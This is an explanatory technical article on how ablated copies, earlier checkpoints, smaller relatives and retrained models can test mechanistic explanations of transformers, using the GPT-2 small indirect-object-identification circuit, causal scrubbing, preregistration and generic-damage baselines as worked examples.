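# Using Weaker or Ablated Models to Test Mechanistic Explanations of Strong Models

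## What mechanistic explanations claim and how weaker models can test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers try to work out which internal parts of a trained network produce a given behaviour and what each part computes. A claim about this is called a mechanistic explanation. For example, one might explain how a network completes a sentence by claiming that one group of components detects the repeated name and another group copies the remaining name. "The network is good at grammar" is not a mechanistic explanation because it doesn't identify any components or what they compute.

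A mechanistic explanation of one network has implications for other networks. If a component does a certain job, a copy of the network without that component should do the job badly, and so should a copy saved before the component formed in training. Researchers can test these implications on weakened models, meaning any models less capable than the one explained.

### The parts of a transformer

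Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the name "Dursley" might become "D", "urs" and "ley". It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

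The list of numbers that runs through the layers at each token position is the residual stream. Layers add to it and never overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in two steps, leaving out some rescaling. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final stream is therefore the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the network's components have added. This lets a researcher estimate how much one term contributed to the answer, or replace that term and run the rest of the network.

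The two kinds of component that write to the residual stream are attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it compares a query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more the head "attends" to that key's position, and it copies a transformed version of the information there into the current position's stream. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

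### Features, circuits, ablations and checkpoints

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that represents a recognisable property of the input or output. For example, a model may extract features such as "animal" and "pet" from the token "dog" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*).

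A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. The best-known small circuit consists of two attention heads. In the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", a previous-token head in an early layer records at the position of "urs" that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "urs" and raises the logit for "urs" as the next token. In general, the circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

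Ablating a component means replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and seeing what changes. If the induction head matters, ablating it should make "urs" a less likely continuation. The choice of replacement can affect the result, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's usual average output as a constant term.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at a given point in its training. Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes, comes with many checkpoints. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used 16 checkpoints per training run to look for heads that attend to the previous token, and found that these heads tend to appear around the thousandth training step.

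### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". One simple rule that gives this answer is to list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and the circuit for it has become the standard example in language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that carry out the rule. They worked backwards from the output, replacing an attention head's contribution along chosen paths with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They kept the heads for which this hurt or helped the answer most, and ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

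On the example sentence the main path runs as follows.

1. At "and", previous-token heads write that the token just before was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "and", where they match on what the previous-token heads wrote. Both classes write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and carry that signal into the queries of the name-mover heads. The effect is to turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
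4. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend to the earlier names, which now means mostly "Mary", and copy the name they attend to into the output.

Two other classes of heads are not part of this path. Negative name-mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name-mover heads take over most of the copying if a researcher ablates the regular name movers.

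The evidence is better for some roles than for others, and it is clearest for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues fed names through these heads' copying weights, the input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Induction heads usually copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, but in this circuit they mainly signal a position. Changing the position they signalled caused at least 88% of the performance drop that came from disrupting the S-inhibition heads directly, while changing only the name had almost no effect. A head's usual job is therefore not enough to establish what it does in a particular circuit. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers almost entirely unexplained, although the model cannot do the task when all but the first are removed.

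Performance on IOI usually means the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, but this measure is generous because it ignores every word except the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the same model and task for giving the right name outright. The distinction matters for weaker models, which may keep the preference between the two names long after they have stopped producing either.

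### Why fitting one model is not enough

Researchers usually test a circuit for faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside their circuit with its average and measured the logit difference. It was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance.

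That is a good score, but an incomplete explanation can also achieve it. If a model contains two separate circuits that can each perform a task, an explanation that covers only one can be perfectly faithful. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared how much each declined. The two declined together when the heads were chosen at random or removed by whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, did about as well on faithfulness but visibly worse when heads were removed.

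An explanation can also be wrong about what the parts compute. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly, and for each circuit an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing. Most of these accounts contradict one another, so a perfect match to behaviour does not identify a single explanation. The numbers can't be assumed to hold for language models, since the network had three neurons in each hidden layer and the count fell when similar networks had to learn several functions at once.

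An explanation may also be true of only one model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names at all.

In each of these failures, the researcher built the explanation already knowing the model's behaviour, then scored it against that same behaviour. Predicting something new is a harder test. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched much of this research, already proposed such a test for circuits, saying that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change.

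The easiest way to start testing an explanation is with new inputs. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name more likely rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they inserted an extra mention of John instead, as a control, the share was 0.4%. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, argues more generally that a real mechanism should predict behaviour under controlled shifts that preserve the mechanism and break competing shortcuts. Explanations often fail this test. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of transformers matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on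 new kinds of input.

Researchers can apply the same idea by weakening the network instead of changing the input. If GPT-2 small kept its name mover heads but lost its S-inhibition heads, the IOI explanation implies that it should still predict one of the two names, but with much less preference for the correct one. This prediction tests the explanation better than predicting only that the model will get worse, since nearly any damage would make it worse.

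Even a specific prediction can be correct when the explanation behind it is wrong. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 models trained to classify strings of parentheses. A model's attention patterns predicted which rule it would apply to unseen strings, even when it did not rely on those patterns to apply the rule. Because a by-product of a mechanism can predict behavior as well as the mechanism itself, prediction supplements intervention but cannot replace it.

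### Four kinds of weakened model

An ablated copy of the strong model is the most direct kind of weaker model. Its weights stay as trained and only the chosen component's output changes, so any change in behaviour follows from the ablation. However, the rest of the network was never trained with that component ablated. Some of the drop in performance may come from unfamiliar activations, and some of the expected drop may not appear because other components compensate.

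Using an earlier checkpoint as the weaker model avoids the artificial damage of ablation. The checkpoint is a working network with the same architecture and starting weights as the strong model, but it has had less training. Many things change between two checkpoints, though, so a circuit and an ability may appear during the same period of training without one causing the other.

A smaller relative has fewer layers, fewer heads or shorter vectors than the strong model, and is ideally trained on the same data. Because it went through its own training run, its components don't match the larger model's by number. The researcher has to search for the counterpart of, say, the sixth head of layer nine, and there may not be one.

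The last kind is a model trained from scratch with its architecture or training changed so that the proposed mechanism cannot form. For example, an induction circuit like the one described above needs heads in two different layers, so a model with a single attention layer cannot contain one. If the ability appears anyway, the mechanism is not necessary for the ability, though the original model might still be using the mechanism.

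*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) draws on all four kinds to argue that induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to improve its predictions as a text goes on. The researchers followed 34 transformers of various sizes through training, ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times, and altered the architecture to shift the point at which induction heads form. They compare the approach to neuroscience, where researchers learn about a brain region from its development and from patients with injuries to it. They consider their causal evidence strong in small attention-only models, but have only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability in large models.

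### The universality hypothesis

An ablated copy and an earlier checkpoint come from the same training run as the model under study. Smaller models from the same family and retrained models are trained separately, so comparisons with them assume that separately trained networks solve a problem in similar ways, which is known as the universality hypothesis.

The question predates research on transformers. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Li and colleagues paired units across the networks by how closely their activations correlated. Many units had a near-perfect match, but the best match for others had a correlation of only about 0.3, which suggests that some features appear in one network but not another.

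Olah and colleagues stated the idea as a general claim in 2020: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their main evidence was the curve detector, a unit that responds to curved edges at a particular angle, which they had seen in four well-known vision models. They rightly called this evidence anecdotal. They also pointed out a weakness in matching features by correlation, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector will often respond to the same pictures even though they are different features.

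In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong universality, the hypothesis that similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the hypothesis that they share underlying principles but each implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary way. They trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, as in adding hours on a clock face or composing two shuffles. The networks consistently used the same algorithm, which represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and reads the answer off the product. Several families of matrices work for a given group, however, and which families a network used, how many, and the order in which it learned them varied with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and data order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence favoured weak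 universality over strong, and warned that "interpreting a single network is insufficient" for understanding others. In a survey of the field three years later, Barez and colleagues still find the weak form better supported.

If only weak universality holds, researchers making a prediction about another model have to specify what should carry over. Trott separates five possibilities: two models' components may do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Two models can match in some of these ways but not others. Across random seeds of the Pythia models, heads that attend to the preceding token formed at very similar points in training, but their positions varied considerably more. A prediction that some head will do this by the two-thousandth step is therefore much better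 suited to a model trained from another seed than a prediction that layer three, head one will do it.

Weak universality also makes a failed test harder to interpret. If a smaller relative performs IOI without anything resembling S-inhibition heads, the account of GPT-2 small may be mistaken, or it may be correct and the smaller model may use a different mechanism. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires an intervention on GPT-2 small itself.

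## Writing down what an explanation predicts for a weaker model

Once the results are in, a researcher can make almost any explanation fit them. If the name mover heads in GPT-2 small do the copying in IOI, ablating them should ruin the model's performance on the task. When Wang and colleagues ablated them, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and they added the eight backup name movers to the circuit to account for this. The addition was reasonable and rested on further experiments, but it revised an explanation that had implied a large drop. Readers can tell such a revision from a successful prediction only if the researchers wrote down beforehand what they expected.

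### From explanation to prediction

Before running the weaker model, a researcher has to settle six things.

1. Which component is necessary, and for what job.
2. How far performance should fall, given as a range.
3. Which inputs should fail first. If IOI depends on detecting the repeated name, sentences that repeat both names should fail before others as the mechanism weakens.
4. Which errors should appear. Without S-inhibition heads, the wrong answers should be "John" and not "the" or "them".
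5. In what order parts and abilities should emerge in training. The preference for "Mary" can't appear before the last of the components it needs, though this leaves open which of those components forms first.
6. What should stay intact. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) offers a model for this: its experiments ablate the circuit for one task and measure accuracy on others as well.

It is safer to predict that some component of the weaker model does a particular job than to predict which numbered head does it, unless the weaker model is an ablated copy of the strong one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but the connections that most of them shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance.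 A prediction about exact connections would have failed even though the computation was the same.

The size of the drop is the hardest thing to derive, but simple arithmetic can help. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" an average probability of 49%, and its logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.56, so "John" gets about 1.4%. If the name movers attend equally to both names without the S-inhibition heads, and both logits move to the midpoint of their old values, the logit difference would be zero and each name would have a probability of about 12%. Damage that scrambled the model would also bring the logit difference to zero, but it would leave much less probability on the two names.

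The table below gives one prediction for each kind of weakened model. Apart from the 3.56, the numbers are invented.

| Weakened model | Directional prediction for the logit difference | Quantitative prediction | What should stay intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small with its S-inhibition heads ablated | Falls | Falls from 3.56 to between −0.5 and 0.5 | "Mary" and "John" together keep at least 20% of the probability |
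| A checkpoint with name movers but no S-inhibition heads yet | Lower than at the end of training | Below 0.5, then above 2.0 within 1,000 steps of the S-inhibition heads forming | Copying a name when the sentence contains only one |
| A smaller relative whose name movers favour "Mary" half as strongly | Lower than in GPT-2 small | Between 1.3 and 2.3 | An extra mention of "John" does no harm |
| A model trained from scratch with only two attention layers | Lower than in a deeper model trained on the same text | Below 0.3, against at least 1.5 in the deeper model | Continuing repeated text, which needs only two layers |

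For the smaller relative, half the preference in attention should give roughly half the logit difference, because Wang and colleagues also found that the more a name mover attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit (the correlation is above 0.81). The prediction for the two-layer model is based on the explanation requiring three layers. One layer has to detect the repeated name, a later one has to carry that signal to the final word, and a third has to copy the other name.

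All four models would probably match the predictions in the directional column even if the explanation were wrong. The predictions in the quantitative column are easier to contradict, but they still need to be compared with a generic-damage baseline, which is the loss expected from equally strong damage elsewhere.

### When a prediction fails

Each of these predictions depends on the explanation and on assumptions about the weaker model or the test, so a failed prediction may mean only that one of those assumptions was false. Researchers seldom state these assumptions. *Position* reports an audit of ten hand-picked interpretability papers, none of which had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims.

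Predictions about an ablated copy assume that no other component compensates. If performance doesn't drop as expected, either the ablated component was unnecessary or another component replaced its function. To find out which, the researcher can repeat the ablation while fixing the outputs of later components that the explanation omits at their original values. If performance now drops, the ablated component was doing its job and the explanation only left out a backup component. If performance still doesn't drop, the claim that the ablated component is necessary was false.

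Ablation also assumes that the rest of the network still receives realistic activations. If the drop is too large or of the wrong kind, such as when the model stops producing names at all, the replacement values alone may be the cause. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) normally replaces the parts missing from its circuits with activations from altered prompts. When it used averages instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation scored zero, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92. A researcher who sees a collapse should repeat the ablation with activations from other real sentences. If the model recovers, the collapse came from the replacement values and is weak evidence about the component's job.

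Predictions for smaller and retrained models, and to some extent for early checkpoints, mainly assume that the weaker model uses the same algorithm as the strong one, which may be false. In the standard IOI sentences, the last name mentioned is always the wrong answer, so a two-layer model could do well by lowering the logit of the most recent name, without detecting repetition. The last prediction in the table would then fail, but that would not be evidence against the explanation of GPT-2 small. The two algorithms can be distinguished with a sentence on which they disagree, such as "John was late. When John and Mary reached the store, the clerk gave a drink to". A model that rejects the repeated name would answer "Mary", and one that rejects the most recent name would answer "John". If GPT-2 small also answered "John", that would be evidence against the explanation itself.

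Every row of the table depends on the metric tracking the capability. The logit difference ignores every word except the two being compared, so rescoring the same outputs by the probability of the right name is a useful check. Scores expressed as a share of the full model's performance are especially unreliable when that model is weak. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), drawing a new set of test prompts could typically shift a circuit's faithfulness by 5.6 percentage points. For one version of a task, the shift was about 122 points, because the score divides by the gap between the full model and an empty circuit, and the full model did hardly better.

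The original plan should also include the follow-up tests, because a researcher who chooses them after a failure can keep trying new ones until one supports the explanation.

### Causal scrubbing

So far the predictions have come from reading an explanation and thinking about what it implies, and two people could do this differently. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to derive them mechanically. The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram of simple computations and matches each one to a part of the model. The diagram then determines which activations should be interchangeable:

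- If the explanation gives a part the same value on two inputs, the researcher may swap that part's activation on one input for its activation on the other.
- If the explanation treats a part as irrelevant, the researcher may use its activation on any input at all.

Suppose the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small encode only the position of the first "John". Then we should be able to swap in their output from a sentence about Alice and Tom, provided the repeated name first occurs at the same position. The algorithm works backwards from the model's output to the input, choosing a permitted swap at random at each step, and makes all the chosen swaps in the same run. If the explanation is right, performance should not change.

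The scrubbed model is an ablated copy from which the researcher has removed everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation, so the test is stricter than checking that a listed component matters. Redwood Research applied it to induction heads in a two-layer model, starting with the usual account of how they work. This hypothesis recovered only 35% of the model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allow information to arrive by some additional routes, and treat three first-layer heads as a special case. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. Because they revised it in response to the scores, the 86% measures how well the account fits and is not a successful prediction.

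Causal scrubbing can also pass a false explanation. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the test data. It may also overrate an explanation that omits components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, because scrambling those components can help the model. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, later wrote that the method makes explanations look bad because they "actually are unimpressive", and that its results led the team to abandon interpretability research.

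### Why averages hide failures

A circuit can match the model well on average and still fail on ordinary sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For each circuit, they tried a million combinations of a test sentence and a second sentence that supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit.

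The IOI circuit's output diverged from the full model's by 5.15 on average and by 14.64 in the worst case, which was the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model answered "Tiffany", but the circuit's top answer was "them". Sentences about a kiss or a necklace were unusually common among the failures, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

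This was a harsher test than the circuit's discoverers had used, because the second sentence could mention a different place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that the explanation doesn't depend on places or objects, which implies that changing them should do no harm. When they kept the place and object the same, the average divergence fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above that average. On some of those sentences, the circuit predicted the subject's name with high confidence.

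A third circuit, which completes phrases like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, did much better. Even on its ten worst combinations, it gave the same top answer as the full model. It diverged most from the full model when the starting year was late in the century and few valid answers remained, which a researcher could have predicted from the task.

Predictions for weaker models should therefore say which inputs will fail and how bad the worst few percent will be. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, if the researcher uses the 96th percentile of the sample as the bound. The predictions should be about classes of inputs, such as sentences with romantic objects, rather than single sentences, because a poor circuit can agree with the model on one input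 by coincidence (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026).

An evaluation should also score agreement on the model's mistakes separately. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on nearly every IOI sentence, so a circuit can agree with it almost all the time without reproducing any of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measures agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

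### Preregistration

Preregistering a study means fixing its predictions, and the rules for scoring them, before the data exist. For claims about circuits, this has to include the settings of the analysis, because a researcher who can choose them afterwards can probably find a circuit to suit the prediction. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of where the behaviour happens and how many components it involves. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed.

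A plan can also include conditions under which a test doesn't count. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied small models that learn to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and then lose the rule later in training. If a measurement failed its own checks, or a change to the training data damaged unrelated abilities, they recorded the prediction as unscoreable rather than passed or failed. They also tested their predictions on public Pythia checkpoints. As they had expected, smaller models lost the rule more completely, with a rank correlation of 0.894 across five sizes. A prediction about exact magnitudes missed its threshold by 0.008, which would have been easy to call a success if the threshold hadn't been fixed in advance.

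In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in unusual detail how their predictions fared. They hypothesize that some tasks require a model to have both a compressed running summary of what it has read and an exact record it can search. They froze their criteria on 10 July 2026 and later added thirteen dated amendments, each before the data it concerned. Of 19 predictions, the data supported 11, partly supported 7 and contradicted 1.

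In one test, small models had to retrieve one of 128 stored facts. A model with only a running summary was wrong 99.4% of the time. Adding a single attention layer, which provides the searchable record, cut the error to 6%, but one of the three training runs missed the preregistered limit of 5%. Chen and colleagues reported the miss, then doubled the training under an amendment, which cut the error to almost zero. They also predicted that the summary and the record would represent information more similarly in models that solved the task. Instead, the two were less similar in those models and most similar in untrained ones. Chen and colleagues scored this prediction as a failure and labelled the revised idea they tested next as a new prediction.

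The amendments make the scorecard somewhat less impressive, since a prediction added partway through can draw on earlier results. Chen and colleagues also describe their claim as computational and not mechanistic. It concerns the kinds of memory a task requires, not which components perform each step. An equivalent scorecard for IOI would need predictions about particular heads, like those in the table above.

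## Measuring what any damage would do

Suppose a researcher claims that certain attention heads do addition, ablates them, and finds that the model can no longer add four numbers but can still name capital cities. This result alone doesn't confirm the claim, because ablating heads that have nothing to do with arithmetic might have produced much the same pattern. Adding four numbers is the more fragile ability, and a model also loses it first when someone adds random noise to all its weights.

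An explanation deserves credit only for predicting effects beyond those that any damage to the model would cause. To set that baseline, a researcher must know how fragile each capability is.

### The order in which capabilities fail

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random MLP neurons, and removing random layers. The other three were compression methods that engineers use to run models with less memory or compute. Wanda and SparseGPT set the weights with the lowest estimated importance to zero, and GPTQ stores weights at lower precision.

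The damaged models then attempted 16 short-answer tasks, including adding numbers, naming capitals, copying a nonsense word and answering science questions. Each task came in four formats: choosing among candidate answers, writing the answer alone, writing it inside a JSON template, and writing it twice.

Guessing gets 25% on a four-option question, so Wang and Bagci rescaled every score to make chance 0 and the intact model's accuracy 1. A model that drops from 85% to 55% on such questions keeps (55 − 25) / (85 − 25), or half, of its capability. They then fitted the formula

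c = exp(−n h)

where c is the share of the capability that remains, h is the strength of the damage, and n is the fragility of the capability. At a given dose, h is the same for every task, while each task in each format has its own n.

At the dose where h = 0.69, a capability with n = 1 keeps 50%, one with n = 2 keeps 25%, and one with n = 0.5 keeps 71%. If h doubles, they keep 25%, 6% and 50%, respectively. More damage lowers every score but never changes their order.

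The formula explained 70% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model and the damage. The kind of damage made little difference to which tasks were fragile. Within a model, task fragilities under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. Task fragilities under compression had a median correlation of 0.875 with those under random damage, even though compression chooses what to remove by the effect on sample text. This agreement came partly from a few extreme tasks. Without the three most robust and the most fragile, the correlation fell to 0.73, still far above chance.

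Wang and Bagci also predicted how much accuracy each task would keep after compression. They estimated h from four calibration tasks and used the formula to predict the other twelve. The median error was 0.11 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 to 0.21 when assuming that every capability loses the same fraction. Using fragilities measured on other model families worked almost as well, so a researcher may not need to measure them for each model. The errors were above the preregistered target of 0.10, but there was little room to improve, because two runs of the same random damage at the same dose differed by 0.117.

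### What makes a capability fragile

Much of a task's fragility depends on its answer margin, the intact model's gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong candidate. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variance in fragility. It predicted fragility better than the intact model's accuracy did in six of seven models.

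Wang and Bagci offer a simple explanation. Damage shifts the gap by a random amount, and the model keeps answering correctly as long as the gap stays positive. Survival then depends only on the ratio of the margin to the typical size of the shift. Combined with the exponential formula, this implies that n is proportional to some negative power of the margin. The fitted power was close to −2, so a capability with twice the margin would be about a quarter as fragile.

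The logit difference in IOI is a kind of answer margin, so the sentences with the smallest logit differences will probably fail first under almost any ablation. Correctly predicting that they will fail first is therefore not evidence for a particular explanation.

Damaged models also tend to lose rare answers before common ones. For capitals, how well a fact survived had a median correlation of 0.42 with how often the country and its capital appeared together in a large text collection. In a control task, where the answers were codes given in the prompt, the correlation with frequency was only 0.08.

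The answer format matters even more. Fragility was about 1.5 times as high when the model wrote only the answer as when it chose among candidates, 2.5 times as high when it wrote JSON, and 8 times as high when it wrote the answer twice. At a dose where choosing keeps 90% of its score, these ratios imply that the other formats keep 85%, 77% and 43%, respectively. Much of the extra loss comes from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format broke the template, and most of those responses still contained the right answer.

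If the target task requires written answers and the control task is multiple choice, almost any ablation will look selective. Published comparisons often have this problem. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. When they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one format, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed in nine of the rankings.

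### Where the shared order breaks down

Within each model, GPTQ damaged tasks in the shared order, but task fragilities under GPTQ had a median correlation of only 0.095 between models. Tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems step by step, were also less predictable. Only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model (62.5%) kept roughly the same place in the order under noise and pruning, below the 75% threshold that Wang and Bagci had set in advance.

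The bigger limitation for testing explanations is that these kinds of damage were spread across the network, whereas an ablation usually hits a few components. As a control, Wang and Bagci removed blocks of consecutive late layers. Only three models gave enough data. In two of them, the order of failure correlated with the order under random noise at just over 0.5, and in the third the correlation was about zero. These results are too limited to be conclusive, but they suggest that the location of the damage affects the order of failure.

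Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of this in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They zeroed weights in the attention or MLP layers of five models with about a billion parameters each, then scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Similar shares of responses showed at least one symptom, 59.4% after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. But MLP damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and the forms of words. Depth mattered too, as damage to early layers caused more problems with grammar and meaning. These differences were modest. MLP damage raised unclear meaning more than any other symptom, but only to 2.2 percentage points above its average rate. Still, a fair baseline should damage the same kind of component at a similar depth.

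### Scoring an explanation

An explanation's score can be the share of the baseline's prediction error that it removes:

score = 1 − (error of the explanation / error of the baseline)

A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative score means the explanation predicted worse than the baseline. Weather forecasters use the same kind of measure to compare a forecast with historical averages. Wang and Bagci's fragilities score about 0.45 against a baseline that assumes uniform decline.

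Here is an example with invented numbers. An explanation says that certain heads detect repeated names in IOI, and a researcher ablates them. Two calibration tasks that the explanation doesn't mention, with fragilities of 1 and 2, keep 80% and 68% of their scores. The least-squares estimate of the damage is

h = (1 × 0.22 + 2 × 0.39) / (1² + 2²) = 0.20

where 0.22 and 0.39 are the values of −ln c for the two tasks. The researcher can now fill in the baseline for the other tasks. The explanation predicts that IOI will nearly disappear and otherwise accepts the baseline.

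| Task | Fragility n | Baseline prediction | Explanation's prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Continuing repeated text | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Naming capitals | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Adding numbers | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The baseline's errors add up to 0.71 and the explanation's to 0.19, so the score is 1 − 0.19/0.71 = 0.73. All of the improvement over the baseline comes from IOI. The 35% loss on addition doesn't show that the heads also do arithmetic, because the baseline predicted a 33% loss. If IOI had kept 0.75 instead of 0.20, the score would have been −3.6.

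The researcher can also calculate how much generic damage would bring IOI down to 0.20, which is h = 1.6. That much damage would leave capitals at 45% and addition at 4%. The ablated model scored much higher on both, at 92% and 65%, so the ablation was far more selective than generic damage.

The formula also suggests a test that doesn't require estimating h. If addition is more fragile than IOI, it should lose more under every kind of damage. If ablating one group of heads hurts addition more, but ablating another hurts IOI more, no fixed pair of fragilities can fit both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

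When two ablations impair different abilities, the result is strong but not conclusive evidence that the abilities depend on separate mechanisms. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports simulations in which a single network design could lose mainly the names of animals or mainly the names of artefacts, depending on its training data and on whether the damage removed connections or added noise to them. The two ablations should therefore be of the same kind and applied to the same trained model.

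### Matched controls

Fragilities measured by damaging the whole network may not carry over to a targeted ablation, so a baseline from ablating similar components is safer. The simplest such baseline comes from ablating the same number of components chosen at random. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five heads selected for their role in maths word problems cut Llama-3.1-8B's performance on such problems by about 41%, while ablating five random heads cut it by about 6%.

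If ablating the chosen components does more damage than ablating random ones, the chosen components matter, but they may matter for every task and not just the one being studied. Huang (2026) had this problem with a copying task in GPT-2 small, described in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* The model saw four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads separately, picked the five with the largest effects on half of the examples, and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 5% for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of heads did as much damage as the chosen five.

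Huang then checked whether ablating the five heads hurt copying more than arithmetic. It did, but about 8% of randomly drawn sets of heads showed at least as large a gap, and in a rerun with more examples about 27% did. The heads clearly affect copying, but there's no good evidence that they are specialised for it.

GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right even when intact, so ablation could not lower its accuracy. Huang instead measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can still fall. A mistake in the ablation code can also ruin the comparison. One existing implementation zeroed values after the attention layer had mixed the outputs of its heads. Its results had almost no correlation with those of the correct method, and none of its top five heads were in the correct method's top five.

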